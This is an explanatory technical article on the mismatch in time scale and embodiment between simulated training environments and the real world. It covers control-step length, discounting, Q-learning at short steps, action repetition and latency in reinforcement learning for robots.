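# Time Scale and Embodiment Mismatch Between Simulated Training Environments and the Real World

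## How a simulated training environment represents time, space and a body

A simulated environment is a program that takes an agent's action and returns the next observation and reward. Researchers use simulated environments instead of the real world to train walking robots, drones, game-playing programs and language-model agents, which are large language models that carry out tasks by taking actions and reading the results. Learning by trial and error takes many trials, and real robots are slow and expensive, they break, and people have to stand by to pick them up. A simulator can run thousands of robots in parallel, faster than real time, and can repeat a trial exactly. But it only approximates time, space and bodies, and a policy trained in it is fitted to those approximations.

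### A simulated walking robot

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. For example, the agent might control a simulated Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot made by Unitree, and have to walk at whatever speed an operator requests. At regular intervals it receives an *observation*, a list of numbers about its situation. In *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation* (2024), that list includes the requested velocity, the body's actual velocity, its orientation, its rate of turn and the distance of each motor from its default position. The agent responds with an *action*, which in the same study is a new target position for each joint. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. A small neural network is often enough for walking. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) used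 one with three layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons to control the Go1, an earlier Unitree robot.

*Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2022) describes the common design for controlling a four-legged robot before proposing an alternative. In the common design, a neural network sets target joint positions at a low frequency. A simple feedback controller runs at a high frequency and drives each joint towards its target, harder the further away the joint is.

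After each action the simulator returns a *reward*, a single number. The environment's designer writes the formula, which might add points for matching the requested speed and subtract points for wasted energy. An *episode* is one attempt, and a *reset* puts the robot back on its feet for the next one. In *How does the structure embedded in learning policy affect learning quadruped locomotion?* (2020), an episode lasted at most 1,000 steps, or 10 seconds of simulated time. It ended early if the robot pitched by more than one radian (about 57 degrees) or its centre of mass sank below 0.3 metres.

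The training algorithm tries to raise the *return*, the total reward over an episode. For a policy π, the expected return is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, E stands for the average over many episodes, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. All of those episodes take place in the simulator. A gait that scores well because of a flaw in the simulated physics therefore counts for as much as one that would work on a pavement.

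### Several clocks at once

Digital simulators advance the equations of motion in small jumps of time, called *physics steps*, and recompute forces, contacts, velocities and positions at each one. Shorter steps generally make the simulation more accurate but require more computation, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026). The policy acts less often than the physics advances, and the time between two actions is called the *control step*. In Isaac Sim, a robot simulator from the chip company NVIDIA, the control step is the physics step multiplied by the number of physics steps per action, according to the simulator's documentation.

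Juhasz and Pfister (2026), in *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?*, simulated a Go2 quadruped navigating a building. The physics ran at 200 Hz, so each physics step covered 0.005 seconds. The robot received commands at 50 Hz, or one every 0.02 seconds, and each command stayed in force for four physics steps. Ten seconds of walking therefore took 500 commands and 2,000 physics steps. Other projects also use a 0.02-second command interval but divide it into a different number of physics steps. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* uses ten, while *Roboclock* (2026), a benchmark for robots that must take account of time, uses five.

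*Simulated time* is the number of physics steps so far multiplied by their length. *Wall-clock time* is the time that passes in the real world. The *real-time factor* is the number of seconds of simulated time that the computer produces per second of wall-clock time, and the documentation of Gazebo, an open-source robot simulator, defines it the same way. At a factor of 1 the simulation runs at the same speed as the real world, and at 10 it runs ten times as fast. Juhasz and Pfister's laptop needed between 170 and 305 seconds to simulate each 180-second episode, a factor of roughly 0.6 to 1.06. Each step takes more computation when there are more bodies to simulate. In *Swarm-in-Blocks* (2025), a study of simulated drone swarms, the factor fell as the number of drones rose, and on one laptop it dropped almost to zero with more than ten drones.

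Some papers invert the ratio. *A Physics-Based Continuum Model for Versatile, Scalable, and Fast Terramechanics Simulation* (2025), which models how soil behaves under vehicles, divides wall-clock time by simulated time, so a factor of 0.5 means the simulation runs twice as fast as real time. The factor for a single robot doesn't measure the total amount of practice. *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion* trained on 4,096 simulated environments in parallel on one graphics card. Even if each environment had run only at real time, together they would have produced more than an hour of experience every second.

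In most training, the time the policy needs to compute an action has no effect on the simulated world. The training program calls a function, usually named "step", with the chosen action. The world advances by one control step, then stands still until the next call. This kind of environment is *turn-based*. The simulated Go2 is in the same position when the action arrives whether the policy takes a millisecond or a minute. A real Go2 keeps moving while its policy computes, so if the policy needed 0.06 seconds per action, three control steps would go by while the legs followed an old command.

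For large models the wait can be much longer than that. *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a low-cost robot arm, timed five systems on the same 45 real-world arrangements of objects. Galaxea 0.5, a policy that drives the arm directly, had a median run of 37.5 seconds. When the language model GPT-6.1 Sol used the same policy, the median was 196.6 seconds. These times include waiting for the models to respond. Each run was timed until the system stopped, whether or not it had succeeded. Quick failures therefore shorten some of the times, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to computation.

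### Simplified space and simplified bodies

*Embodiment* means the agent's body, including its shape, motors, sensors, the computer it runs on, and the physical limits of each. A simulator simplifies both this body and the space around it, and the designer decides how much.

Juhasz and Pfister's experiment shows how much results can depend on that decision, even without a real robot. They had the language model Claude Opus 5 write 16 navigation programs and ran them all in two simulators. Each program had to guide a simulated Go2 robot on four trips across a building of 14 by 10 metres within 180 simulated seconds, and halfway through, a door closed on the shortest route. In the cruder simulator, the Go2 was a disc with a radius of 0.30 metres that moved exactly as commanded. In the finer one, it had an oblong body and four legs, and a separate walking policy turned each command into footsteps.

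Six of the 16 programs succeeded in one simulator and failed in the other. Four succeeded with the disc and failed with the legs, and two did the reverse, so the crude version was not simply an easier test. Juhasz and Pfister suggest this may be because a walking robot does not move exactly as commanded, and some programs tolerated this better than others. Each program ran only once in the finer simulator, so chance may also explain some of the differences. The finer simulator was also far from complete. It gave the programs the robot's exact position at every moment and calculated the readings of the lidar, a laser distance sensor, from a flat floor plan.

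### The sim-to-real gap and its causes

*Sim-to-real transfer* means taking a policy trained in simulation and using it in the real world. Roboticists call it zero-shot if the policy gets no further training on the real machine. The *sim-to-real gap* is the performance the policy loses in the transfer. Many writers also call this the "reality gap", but Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two ideas that are often confused under that name.

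Their *reality gap* is a difference between environments. To measure its main part, one takes the situations and actions that occur in the real environment, compares what the simulator predicts will happen next with what does happen, and averages the discrepancy. A second measure does the same for what the sensors report. Because the average runs over real situations, an error in a corner of the simulator that the robot never visits in reality adds nothing to it. Their *performance gap* belongs to a particular policy:

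G(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

G is the difference between the expected return in simulation and in reality, and corresponds to the sim-to-real gap defined above. The survey describes the aim of transfer as making G small. But a small G is useful only if the return in reality is also high, because a robot that stands still and gets zero return in both simulation and reality has a G of zero.

Aljalbout and colleagues group the causes of the reality gap into four categories and give a typical symptom of each cause. The table lists some of these causes and symptoms.

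| Source of the gap | Common simplification in simulators | The real counterpart | Symptom on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Rigid parts, ideal joints, contact at single points, no battery | Parts bend, joints have play, surfaces deform and slip, voltage drops under load | The robot slips, overshoots or produces too little torque |
| Perception | Perfect lenses, noise of a fixed and simple kind | Distorted images, noise that varies with motion, temperature and surface | Observations look unlike those in training |
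| Actuation | Motors deliver the requested torque instantly | Motors lag, have dead zones and sit behind filters that the manufacturer does not disclose | Movements are jerky, late or unstable |
| System design | Perfect communication, no safety stops, resets that place every object exactly | Delays, lost messages, virtual walls, no such resets | The robot freezes, or scores differ from those in simulation |

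The last row covers problems that a better physics engine would not fix. The episodes described earlier ended when the robot's centre of mass fell below a set height. A simulator can read that height directly, but a real robot has to estimate it from its sensors. More generally, according to the survey, rewards and stopping rules in simulation often depend on information that is not available in the real world.

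According to the survey, a perfect simulator is out of reach, but transfer does not require one because a policy can be robust to the remaining differences. Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's properties during training, aims for that robustness. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, show how much transfer depends on the policy. When their group moved the gait that scored best in simulation to a real four-legged robot, its score changed by more than 100 percent. The difference was under 10 percent for good gaits selected with the help of a few real tests, which showed where the simulator was trustworthy. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis also report that search algorithms regularly find bugs in simulators. For example, some simulated robots "explode", breaking their own joints, because the burst throws the main body forward at high speed and the score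 rewards distance.

### From small wheeled robots to language models

The term "reality gap" comes from evolutionary robotics, a field that develops robot controllers by repeatedly selecting and mutating the best ones. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. Three years later, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey of the University of Sussex tested this with the Khepera, a two-wheeled cylindrical robot 5.8 centimetres across. Their simulator advanced in steps of a tenth of a second. They evolved controllers with no simulated noise, with as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, and with twice as much.

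Without noise in the simulation, one controller learned to circle its arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time, which earned a high score. The real Khepera never turned by quite the same angle twice, and the controller was also blind on one side, so the robot ran into things. With too much noise, one light-seeking controller came to rely on random jolts to push it forward, and on the real robot it jittered from side to side and barely advanced. Behaviour in simulation matched reality best at the measured noise level, with average marks of about 8 out of 10 on both tasks, against 5.4 to 6.8 in the other conditions. The evidence is thin by later standards, since Jakobi and colleagues gave the marks themselves and ran five evolutions per condition, though the pattern of failure has held up better than the numbers.

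The same problem later arose in reinforcement learning with large neural networks. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained a four-legged robot to trot and gallop in simulation, then got both gaits to work on the real robot. To do this, they modeled its motors accurately, added latency to the simulator and varied the physics during training.

Since then the idea has spread to agents without a body. It appears in the titles of *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026), where "foundation model" means a large general-purpose model, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which concerns programs that simulate human users. In November 2026 the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) used it in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* to explain why AI has transformed programming and mathematics faster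 than other professions. Go, computer code and machine-checked proofs follow the same exact rules in training as in use, so skills transfer almost completely. Most office work involves other people, whom nobody can simulate well. Lee compares this with the difference between walking and hammering, because the floor stays still under a robot while a hammer shifts in its hand with every blow.

The comparison is plausible, but Lee argues from examples and does not measure the gap for any profession. The hammering example is also weaker than it looks, because the clip shows a simulated hand with an awkward grip. That is evidence of an odd technique learned in simulation, but not direct evidence of failure on a real hand. Aljalbout and colleagues count assembly and other contact-heavy tasks among the successes of sim-to-real transfer.

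Any mismatch between training and use, whether for a walking robot or a language-model agent, raises three questions: how the simulated environment differs from the real one, what the agent learns because of that difference, and how much performance it loses on transfer. Each question needs its own answer, because not every difference affects what the agent learns, and an agent can learn odd habits that don't reduce its performance in the real world.

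## Steps and seconds: how the length of a control step changes what is learned

A learning agent counts steps, but the world it acts in runs in seconds. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, relate the two by

t = k · δt

where k is the number of control steps so far, δt is the length of one step in seconds and t is the time that has passed in the environment. The designer of a simulated environment usually picks δt once, and other people then tune their training algorithms to it. Many of the settings they tune count steps. If someone later changes δt, perhaps because the real robot's computer is slower, those settings keep their numbers but stand for different lengths of time.

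With a fixed discount factor γ, a longer control step makes the agent look further ahead in time. As a rule of thumb, the agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37 percent of its weight, and later rewards still count a little. If each step lasts δt seconds, the horizon is δt/(1 − γ) seconds. For γ = 0.99, that is about 2 seconds at 50 Hz, the command rate of the simulated Go2 described earlier, and about 10 seconds at 10 Hz. Two seconds may be enough for learning to recover from a stumble, but it is too short for learning a detour that slows the robot now and brings more reward eight seconds later.

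To keep the horizon fixed in seconds, Tallec and colleagues define γ per second and convert it to a factor per step:

γ_δt = γ^δt

When an agent moves from 50 Hz to 10 Hz, each step lasts as long as five old ones, so it needs five steps' worth of discounting. A discount factor of 0.99 becomes 0.99^5, or about 0.951. That gives a horizon of about 20 steps, which at 10 Hz is still 2 seconds.

| Control rate | Length of a step | Horizon with γ = 0.99 | γ needed for a 2-second horizon |
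|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | 0.1 s | 10 s | 0.951 |
| 50 Hz | 0.02 s | 2 s | 0.99 |
| 200 Hz | 0.005 s | 0.5 s | 0.9975 |
| 1,000 Hz | 0.001 s | 0.1 s | 0.9995 |

Rewards need a similar correction. A robot that earns one point per step for staying upright collects 50 points a second at 50 Hz and 10 at 10 Hz. Tallec and colleagues therefore treat the reward r as a rate per second and give r · δt at each step. Multiplying every reward by the same number does not change which policy is best, but many environments mix per-step rewards with one-time rewards, such as a small energy penalty at each step and a bonus for reaching a goal. Going from 10 Hz to 50 Hz without the correction makes the energy penalty per second five times as large relative to the bonus, and the agent may learn to stay where it is.

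### Episodes that end on a timer

Most simulated episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, and this limit can also change how far ahead an agent looks. The *state value* V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. For a robot that earns one point per step for standing and can stand for ever, with γ = 0.99, it is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. A common way to learn V(s) is to move the estimate towards r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. When an episode ends, the training program replaces V(s′) with zero. That makes sense after a fall, because a fallen robot earns nothing more.

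Counting no reward after the last step makes less sense when the episode ends because the timer has run out. A robot standing upright on the last step has a value of 1, although the same posture was worth almost 100 at the start of the episode. If the observation contains no clock, the network cannot distinguish the two situations and learns a value in between. The average return from standing is about 90 over an episode of 1,000 steps, but about 57 over an episode of 200. Standing therefore seems less valuable than it is, and the agent learns to give future rewards less weight than its discount factor implies.

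The right fix depends on whether the deadline exists in the real task. If the timer is only there to give the agent fresh starting positions, the training program should treat it as an interruption and keep the estimate V(s′) for the last state. If the deadline is real, the agent's observation needs to include the remaining time, and the agent may then have good reason to behave differently near the end. A robot scored on the distance it covers in ten seconds should throw itself forward at the last moment, because the fall comes after the scoring stops, but the same habit would just make a robot that has to keep walking fall over. Time limits are also counted in steps, so 1,000 steps last 20 seconds at 50 Hz but only 5 seconds at 200 Hz.

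### Why Q-learning fails at very short steps

Tallec and colleagues proved that shorter steps undermine Q-learning, one of the main families of reinforcement learning algorithms, even though they let an agent react sooner. Q-learning estimates the *action value* Q(s, a), the expected return if the agent takes action a for one control step and follows its policy after that. The agent then picks the action with the highest Q.

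The proof starts from the definition of the action value, with the corrected reward and discount:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) · δt + γ^δt · V(s′)

Let F(s, a) be the rate at which the state changes under action a. After a short step the new state is about s + F(s, a) · δt. If V is smooth, then V(s′) is about V(s) + ∇V(s) · F(s, a) · δt, where ∇V(s) is the slope of the value at s. For a short step, γ^δt is about 1 + δt · ln γ. Putting these into the definition and dropping terms in δt² gives

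Q(s, a) ≈ V(s) + δt · [ r(s, a) + ∇V(s) · F(s, a) + ln γ · V(s) ]

The action appears only inside the bracket, and δt multiplies the bracket. As δt shrinks to zero, the values of all actions approach the same number, V(s), so in the limit Q contains no information about which action is better. Steering the wrong way for a millisecond hardly matters if the agent can correct it in the next millisecond.

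Suppose a state is worth 100 points and steering left is better than steering right by one point per second. The two action values differ by 0.1 points at 10 Hz, 0.02 at 50 Hz and 0.001 at 1,000 Hz. A neural network that estimates values near 100 with an error of half a point probably would not rank the actions correctly, though an exact table of Q-values would. Correcting the discount factor doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the corrected one.

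Exploration also fails when steps are very short. Many Q-learning agents explore by taking a random action with some small probability at each step. Tallec and colleagues show that at very short steps these random actions average out, so the agent follows a smooth, predictable path and discovers little. Learning rates, which set how far each update moves the network, must shrink in proportion to δt. If they shrink faster, the network's parameters stay at their initial values, and if they shrink more slowly, the parameters can grow without limit in an arbitrarily short physical time.

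The proof does not cover algorithms such as PPO, a common choice for walking robots, which adjust the policy directly instead of picking the action with the highest Q. These algorithms may have a different problem. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) cites a 2006 result by Rémi Munos that the variance of policy gradients, the estimates used to make these adjustments, can become infinite in the same limit.

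### Advantage updating

In 1994 Leemon Baird identified the collapse informally and proposed learning the bracket itself. This means dividing the vanishing difference by the length of the step:

A(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / δt

The resulting rescaled *advantage* stays finite as δt shrinks and still ranks the actions. Baird called the method advantage updating and tested it only on a simple linear problem with a quadratic cost.

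Deep Advantage Updating, an algorithm by Tallec and colleagues, uses one neural network to estimate V and another to estimate A. The training program combines them as Q = V + δt · A, where δt is the length of a control step, and trains the sum much as in ordinary Q-learning. Without a further constraint, V could rise and δt · A fall by the same amount without changing Q. The program therefore subtracts the advantage of the policy's preferred action, which forces that action's advantage to zero. The exploration noise drifts gradually over physical time instead of changing completely at every step, and the learning rates are proportional to δt.

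The experiments compared the new algorithm, Deep Advantage Updating, with DDPG, a Q-learning method for continuous actions, on five simulated control tasks with several step lengths each, averaging results over five runs. Deep Advantage Updating performed reasonably at every step length on a pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "Ant". With shorter steps, DDPG got worse on Ant and on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, and became more erratic on the pendulum, even though its discount factor had been corrected for step length. Correcting its rewards and learning rates as well gave slightly worse results, so rescaling these quantities is not enough to make ordinary Q-learning work with short steps.

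The new algorithm did not work equally well on every task. Results on Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, were too noisy to compare, and results on Half-Cheetah still depended on the step length. Tallec and colleagues suggest that this is because the cheetah can also move on its head or back, which makes the value jump between neighbouring states, while the proof assumes a smooth value function V. Real legged robots probably have the same problem, since a small difference in foot placement can determine whether the robot falls.

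### Steps of uneven length

So far every step has had the same length, but real computers and networks don't keep perfect time. De Asis and Sutton found a small error in the usual definition of the return that starts to matter when steps vary. The usual return gives the first reward full weight, as if it arrived at the moment of the action. In most robotics environments it arrives with the next observation, one step later. Their correction starts discounting earlier:

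G = γ^Δ₁ · R₁ · Δ₁ + γ^(Δ₁+Δ₂) · R₂ · Δ₂ + …

where R₁ and R₂ are successive rewards, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the lengths of the steps before them, and γ is the discount per second. When all steps are equally long, this multiplies the whole return by a constant and changes nothing about which policy is best. When a step takes a full second because of a communication error, the correction discounts the reward at the end of it by a full second, and the usual formula does not discount it at all.

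The experiment tested the correction on a simulated motor that had to reach a target angle. Steps averaged about 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds with random variation, and one in a hundred lasted about a second. Over 100 runs of 25 simulated minutes each, when both versions were well tuned, the corrected return never did worse and sometimes did significantly better, with larger gains at longer steps. The experiment used a discount of 0.25 per second, which gives a horizon of less than a second and makes the correction unusually important. With γ = 0.99 per step, the weights the two definitions give the first reward differ by only 1 percent.

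Nguyen (2026), in *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow*, ran a more demanding test by training agents on steps that varied widely within the same episode. The simulated cheetah's steps ranged from 2 to 30 milliseconds, with about 89 percent short and 10 percent long. Nguyen's algorithm, CT-SAC, builds on the bracket from the proof above. For each transition, it estimates how fast the value changed by dividing by the step's actual length, then uses that estimate to update the value. Nguyen compared it with other algorithms, including SAC and TD3, which are widely used and designed for fixed steps. Nguyen then tested the same policies at regular steps. The table gives average returns over 12 runs.

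| Task | CT-SAC, irregular steps | Best fixed-step algorithm, irregular steps | CT-SAC, regular steps | Best fixed-step algorithm, regular steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 935 | 730 | 605 | 456 |
| Walker | 1,036 | 680 | 610 | 509 |
| Humanoid | 387 | 73 | 405 | 77 |
| Quadruped | 960 | 523 | 530 | 328 |

The humanoid result is the most striking because the fixed-step algorithms barely learned to walk. But every policy in the table trained on irregular steps, so the last two columns don't show whether irregular training is better than ordinary training for a robot that will run at a steady rate. CT-SAC also took longer to train. On the cheetah, for example, it took 10.6 hours, compared with 6.3 for SAC.

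Two of Nguyen's other results suggest that treating time correctly in theory is not enough. Two earlier algorithms designed for continuous time did worse than SAC on all four tasks, which Nguyen attributes to training objectives that are hard to optimise. When Nguyen multiplied SAC's rewards by the length of each step, the results were in most cases worse or statistically indistinguishable. That fits what Tallec and colleagues saw when they corrected DDPG's rewards.

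### Holding an action for several steps

A simpler way to avoid very short steps is *action repetition*, where the agent chooses an action and the environment applies it for several steps. Each choice then has a larger effect, so the action values differ more and random exploration carries the agent further. However, the agent learns coarser behaviour, because it has to pick actions that remain acceptable until the next decision and cannot correct a mistake in between. Repetition also lengthens the horizon in seconds if the training program counts five repeated steps as one and leaves γ unchanged, as in the move from 50 Hz to 10 Hz.

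The designer normally fixes the number of repeats in advance, but in *TARC* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2025) the policy chooses it. At each decision, the policy outputs an action and the number of steps to hold it, up to a set maximum. The reward for the decision is the discounted sum of the rewards during the hold, minus a fixed penalty. Holding an action longer incurs the penalty less often, but the policy learns to accept more penalties when the situation demands quick reactions. In another version, the designer limits the number of decisions, and the training program adjusts the penalty until the policy stays within the limit.

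Policies that varied how often they made decisions were trained in simulation and then run, without further training, on a radio-controlled car and a Unitree Go1. The Go1's policy made 365 decisions per 1,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary 50 Hz policy, and scored higher in all three test scenarios. It made 16.7 decisions a second when the robot stood still and 50 when someone pushed it. The car had to park in reverse after a half-turn, which usually required a drift. Its rewards did not differ measurably from those of a fixed 30 Hz policy, but five runs per policy could have been too few to reveal a modest difference.

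It is less clear how much of this comes from adapting the rate rather than simply lowering it. In simulation, Sukhija and colleagues also trained a Go1 policy at a fixed 20 Hz, close to the adaptive policy's average. Mean rewards were comparable, but the adaptive policy was much more consistent. Its average rewards ranged from 29.7 to 30.6 across five training runs, against 21.5 to 31.7 at the fixed rate. So adaptation mainly made training more reliable. Holding an action also delays the policy's response to disturbances. At 16.7 decisions a second, a push that arrives just after a decision gets no new response from the policy for up to 0.06 seconds. This delay is harmless for a standing Go1, but a longer maximum hold would be riskier.

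### Running at a different rate from training

A policy trained with one step length often has to run with another, because the real camera is slower than the simulated one or the real controller is faster. The simple approach is to keep the policy and repeat or interpolate its actions. Nhu, Son and Lin (2025), in *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control*, compared this with giving the agent the step length. Their agent plans by trying out actions in a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action. An ordinary world model learns to predict one fixed step ahead, so predicting 30 milliseconds ahead with steps of 2.5 milliseconds takes 12 chained predictions, and errors build up. The time-aware model takes the step length as an input and covers the same 30 milliseconds with a single prediction.

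The time-aware model trained with a random step length between 1 and 50 milliseconds in each episode. On nine simulated robot-arm tasks, it performed better at long steps than an ordinary model that had trained at 2.5 milliseconds and repeated its actions to fill the longer steps. At 50 milliseconds, it still opened a tap in about 90 percent of attempts. It needed no more training data, and on the tasks tracked during training it did at least as well as the ordinary model even at 2.5 milliseconds. On three tasks, Nhu and colleagues also trained ordinary models at fixed steps of 10 milliseconds or more. Those models failed at every step length, which suggests that the ordinary model's weakness at long steps was not simply a result of training at too short a step. Each result rests on three training runs with ten test episodes each, all in simulation. The designer also still has to find a suitable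 range of step lengths by trial and error.

Sometimes training data are available only at one coarse rate. In *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy can learn from such data and then act more often. Their method, PhiBE-PI, uses the change in state over each recorded step to estimate how fast the value is changing, and ranks actions by their effect per second. The ordinary method used for comparison ranks actions by the effect of holding them for the whole recorded step. Both learned to balance a simulated pole on a cart from the same 8,000 recorded transitions, in which each push lasted 0.1215 seconds (shorter if the pole fell). In test episodes of 12.15 seconds, the policies then chose a new push either at the same interval or 10 to 100 times as often.

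At the training interval, the ordinary method kept the pole up for 5.37 seconds on average, compared with 1.23 for PhiBE-PI. At an interval 100 times shorter, PhiBE-PI did better, averaging 8.87 seconds to the ordinary method's 3.19. PhiBE-PI did best at an interval 10 times shorter than the training interval, averaging 9.44 seconds, though 52 percent of its attempts still ended in a fall. The change in ranking is what one would expect if each method learned pushes suited to a different duration. A push that is right for an instant overshoots when the cart holds it for an eighth of a second. PhiBE-PI is therefore useful when the real controller will run at a higher rate than the training data, but a poor choice when the two rates match.

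Yao and colleagues also show that recording data at shorter steps can hurt learning even when the ranking of actions is preserved. In one of their test problems, an action moves the state by an amount proportional to δt, while random noise moves it by an amount proportional to √δt. At δt = 0.02 the noise is about 7 times as large as the strongest action's effect, and at δt = 0.0001 it is 100 times as large. With 2,000 recorded transitions, the learned policy fell short of the best possible score of 2 by an average of 0.003 at the longer step and 0.817 at the shorter one. Advantage updating cannot correct this error, because the information is missing from the data. More data would average out the noise, but the number of transitions needed grows as the step shrinks.

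Policies that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations have no discount factor and no Q-values that could collapse, but they are still tied to the rate at which the demonstrations were recorded. In *ODE Policy*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to output how fast each command should change instead of the command itself. Adding up these changes gives a continuous curve from which the robot's controller can read commands at any rate. A policy trained on simulated tabletop tasks at 20 Hz succeeded in 94.8 percent of attempts at that rate. Without retraining, it succeeded in 93.3 percent at 40 Hz and 92.5 percent at 80 Hz. They call the experiment preliminary, and it used a single training run.

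The higher rates put the commands closer together in time but did not make the policy react sooner. The policy processes a new camera image once per action chunk, and a chunk lasts 0.4 seconds whether it contains 8 commands at 20 Hz or 32 at 80 Hz. If an object slips just after that image is taken, the robot follows the old plan for the rest of the chunk at any of the three rates.

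## Acting in a world that does not wait: delay in reinforcement learning

An action takes effect some time after the observation it is based on. A car driving at 20 metres per second with 100 milliseconds of latency travels 2 metres in that time. Suppose its policy learned to brake in a simulator without latency, and full braking slows the car at 8 metres per second squared. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so the policy learned to brake 25 metres before the stop line. On the road, the brakes engage 2 metres late, and the car stops 2 metres past the line.

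### The turn-based loop and the real-time loop

Suppose a policy needs 30 milliseconds to compute an action, but the control step is only 20 milliseconds. A turn-based environment pauses while the policy computes, so the action takes effect in the same state that the policy observed.

A real-time environment keeps changing while the policy computes. Suppose a control step lasts 20 milliseconds and the policy takes 30 milliseconds to compute an action. During the first step, the robot follows its previous command. The policy is still computing when the second step begins, so the robot falls back on a *default action*, such as repeating the last command or doing nothing. The new action takes effect when the third step begins, at 40 milliseconds. By then the observation behind it is two control steps old. A policy that computes one action at a time also controls only every second step, and the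 robot uses the default action in between.

In *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot*, Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018) list six operations in a typical simulated training step. The program converts the action into a motor command, advances the simulation, reads the simulated sensors, builds the observation and reward, updates the policy and chooses the next action. Simulated time passes only while the program advances the simulation. On a real robot, time passes during all six operations, so their delays add up when they run one after another.

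Mahmood and colleagues therefore ran the operations concurrently when they trained a UR5, an industrial robot arm, to move its fingertip to random targets. One process exchanged messages with the arm every 8 milliseconds and repeated the last command until a new one was ready. A second process chose a new action every 40 milliseconds and made the slow policy updates between episodes. Over a wired connection, the arm learned the task reliably in 100 minutes of practice.

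Small changes in timing undid much of this. Messages arrived 7.8 to 8.6 milliseconds apart over a wired connection but 0.2 to 127 milliseconds apart over Wi-Fi, and learning was clearly worse over Wi-Fi. Random delays averaging 80 milliseconds in choosing actions also hurt learning significantly. Random delays averaging only 2 milliseconds in sending commands to the arm prevented learning entirely, perhaps because they disturbed the arm's own controller as well as the policy. Each setting had five training runs. Mahmood and colleagues did not try the one-after-another loop on the arm, so their results show that delays hurt learning but not how much the concurrent design helped.

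### Acting before learning

An agent that learns while it acts can shorten its delay by reordering its operations. SARSA, a standard algorithm that updates its action values after every step, observes the new state, chooses an action, learns from the previous step and only then acts. Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues (2018), in *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments*, moved the action before the learning. The new order makes no difference in a turn-based environment, because both versions choose the same actions and learn from the same experience.

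They tested the two versions on a robot arm that had to stop moving as soon as a signal appeared, and lengthened the learning update by up to half a second to imitate an algorithm that needs more computation. The reordered version's median reaction time was about half the added delay, because on average the signal appeared halfway through an update. The standard version also had to finish that update before detecting the signal, but then ran another full update before stopping. With a half-second update, the reordered version took about 0.25 seconds to react and the standard version took about 0.75 seconds.

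In a second test, which added 50 milliseconds to each update, four people pressed a button to stop the arm just before it crushed an egg. The standard version failed to stop in time more than four times as often as a hard-wired stop, while the reordered version did about as well as the hard-wired one. Reordering is most useful on small computers that can run only one process at a time. It makes no difference once training is finished, though the policy still needs time to compute each action.

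### Why the latest observation is not enough

Retraining the car with latency in the simulator would teach it to brake 27 metres before the line, but this does not fully solve the problem, because the right action also depends on commands that have not yet taken effect. At 50 Hz, a delay of 100 milliseconds is five control steps, so five commands are always pending. Two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, both 27 metres from the line, can therefore receive the same observation but need different actions. If the first car's pending commands keep its speed constant, it must command full braking now. If the second car's pending commands are all for full braking, continuing to brake fully would stop it 2 metres short, so it should ease off.

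Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, which is called the Markov property. Delay breaks this assumption because the future also depends on actions that the agent has chosen but the environment has not yet carried out. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, restore it by adding the pending action to the state. In their real-time decision process the agent has exactly one step to choose an action, and the state becomes

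x_t = (s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the ordinary state at the start of step t, and a_t is the action the agent chose during the previous step, which the environment applies during step t. While the environment moves from s_t to the next state, the policy uses x_t to compute the next action. Ramstedt and Pal prove that this setup is equivalent to an ordinary turn-based environment with the larger state, so existing algorithms can run on it unchanged.

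They don't run equally well, however. SAC, one of the fixed-step algorithms mentioned earlier, got worse on simulated walking tasks when Ramstedt and Pal made them real-time. In real time, a newly chosen action affects neither the current reward nor the next physical state, so SAC needs two updates instead of one to learn its effect. Ramstedt and Pal's own algorithm, RTAC, has this one-step lag built in and learned faster than SAC in real time. It also beat SAC running without delay on four of six tasks. They suggest that this second advantage comes from merging two of RTAC's neural networks into one. Better handling of delay can't explain it, because SAC had no delay to handle.

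With a delay of k steps, the state has to include all k pending actions:

x_t = (s_t, a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+k−1})

If the agent can choose among |A| actions, a delay of k steps multiplies the number of possible states by |A|^k. With six actions, that is a factor of 7,776 for a delay of 5 steps and about 470 billion for a delay of 15. For a robot with 12 motors, each step of delay adds 12 numbers to the policy's input. A neural network can generalise across similar combinations, so training does not have to cover every one, but learning still becomes harder.

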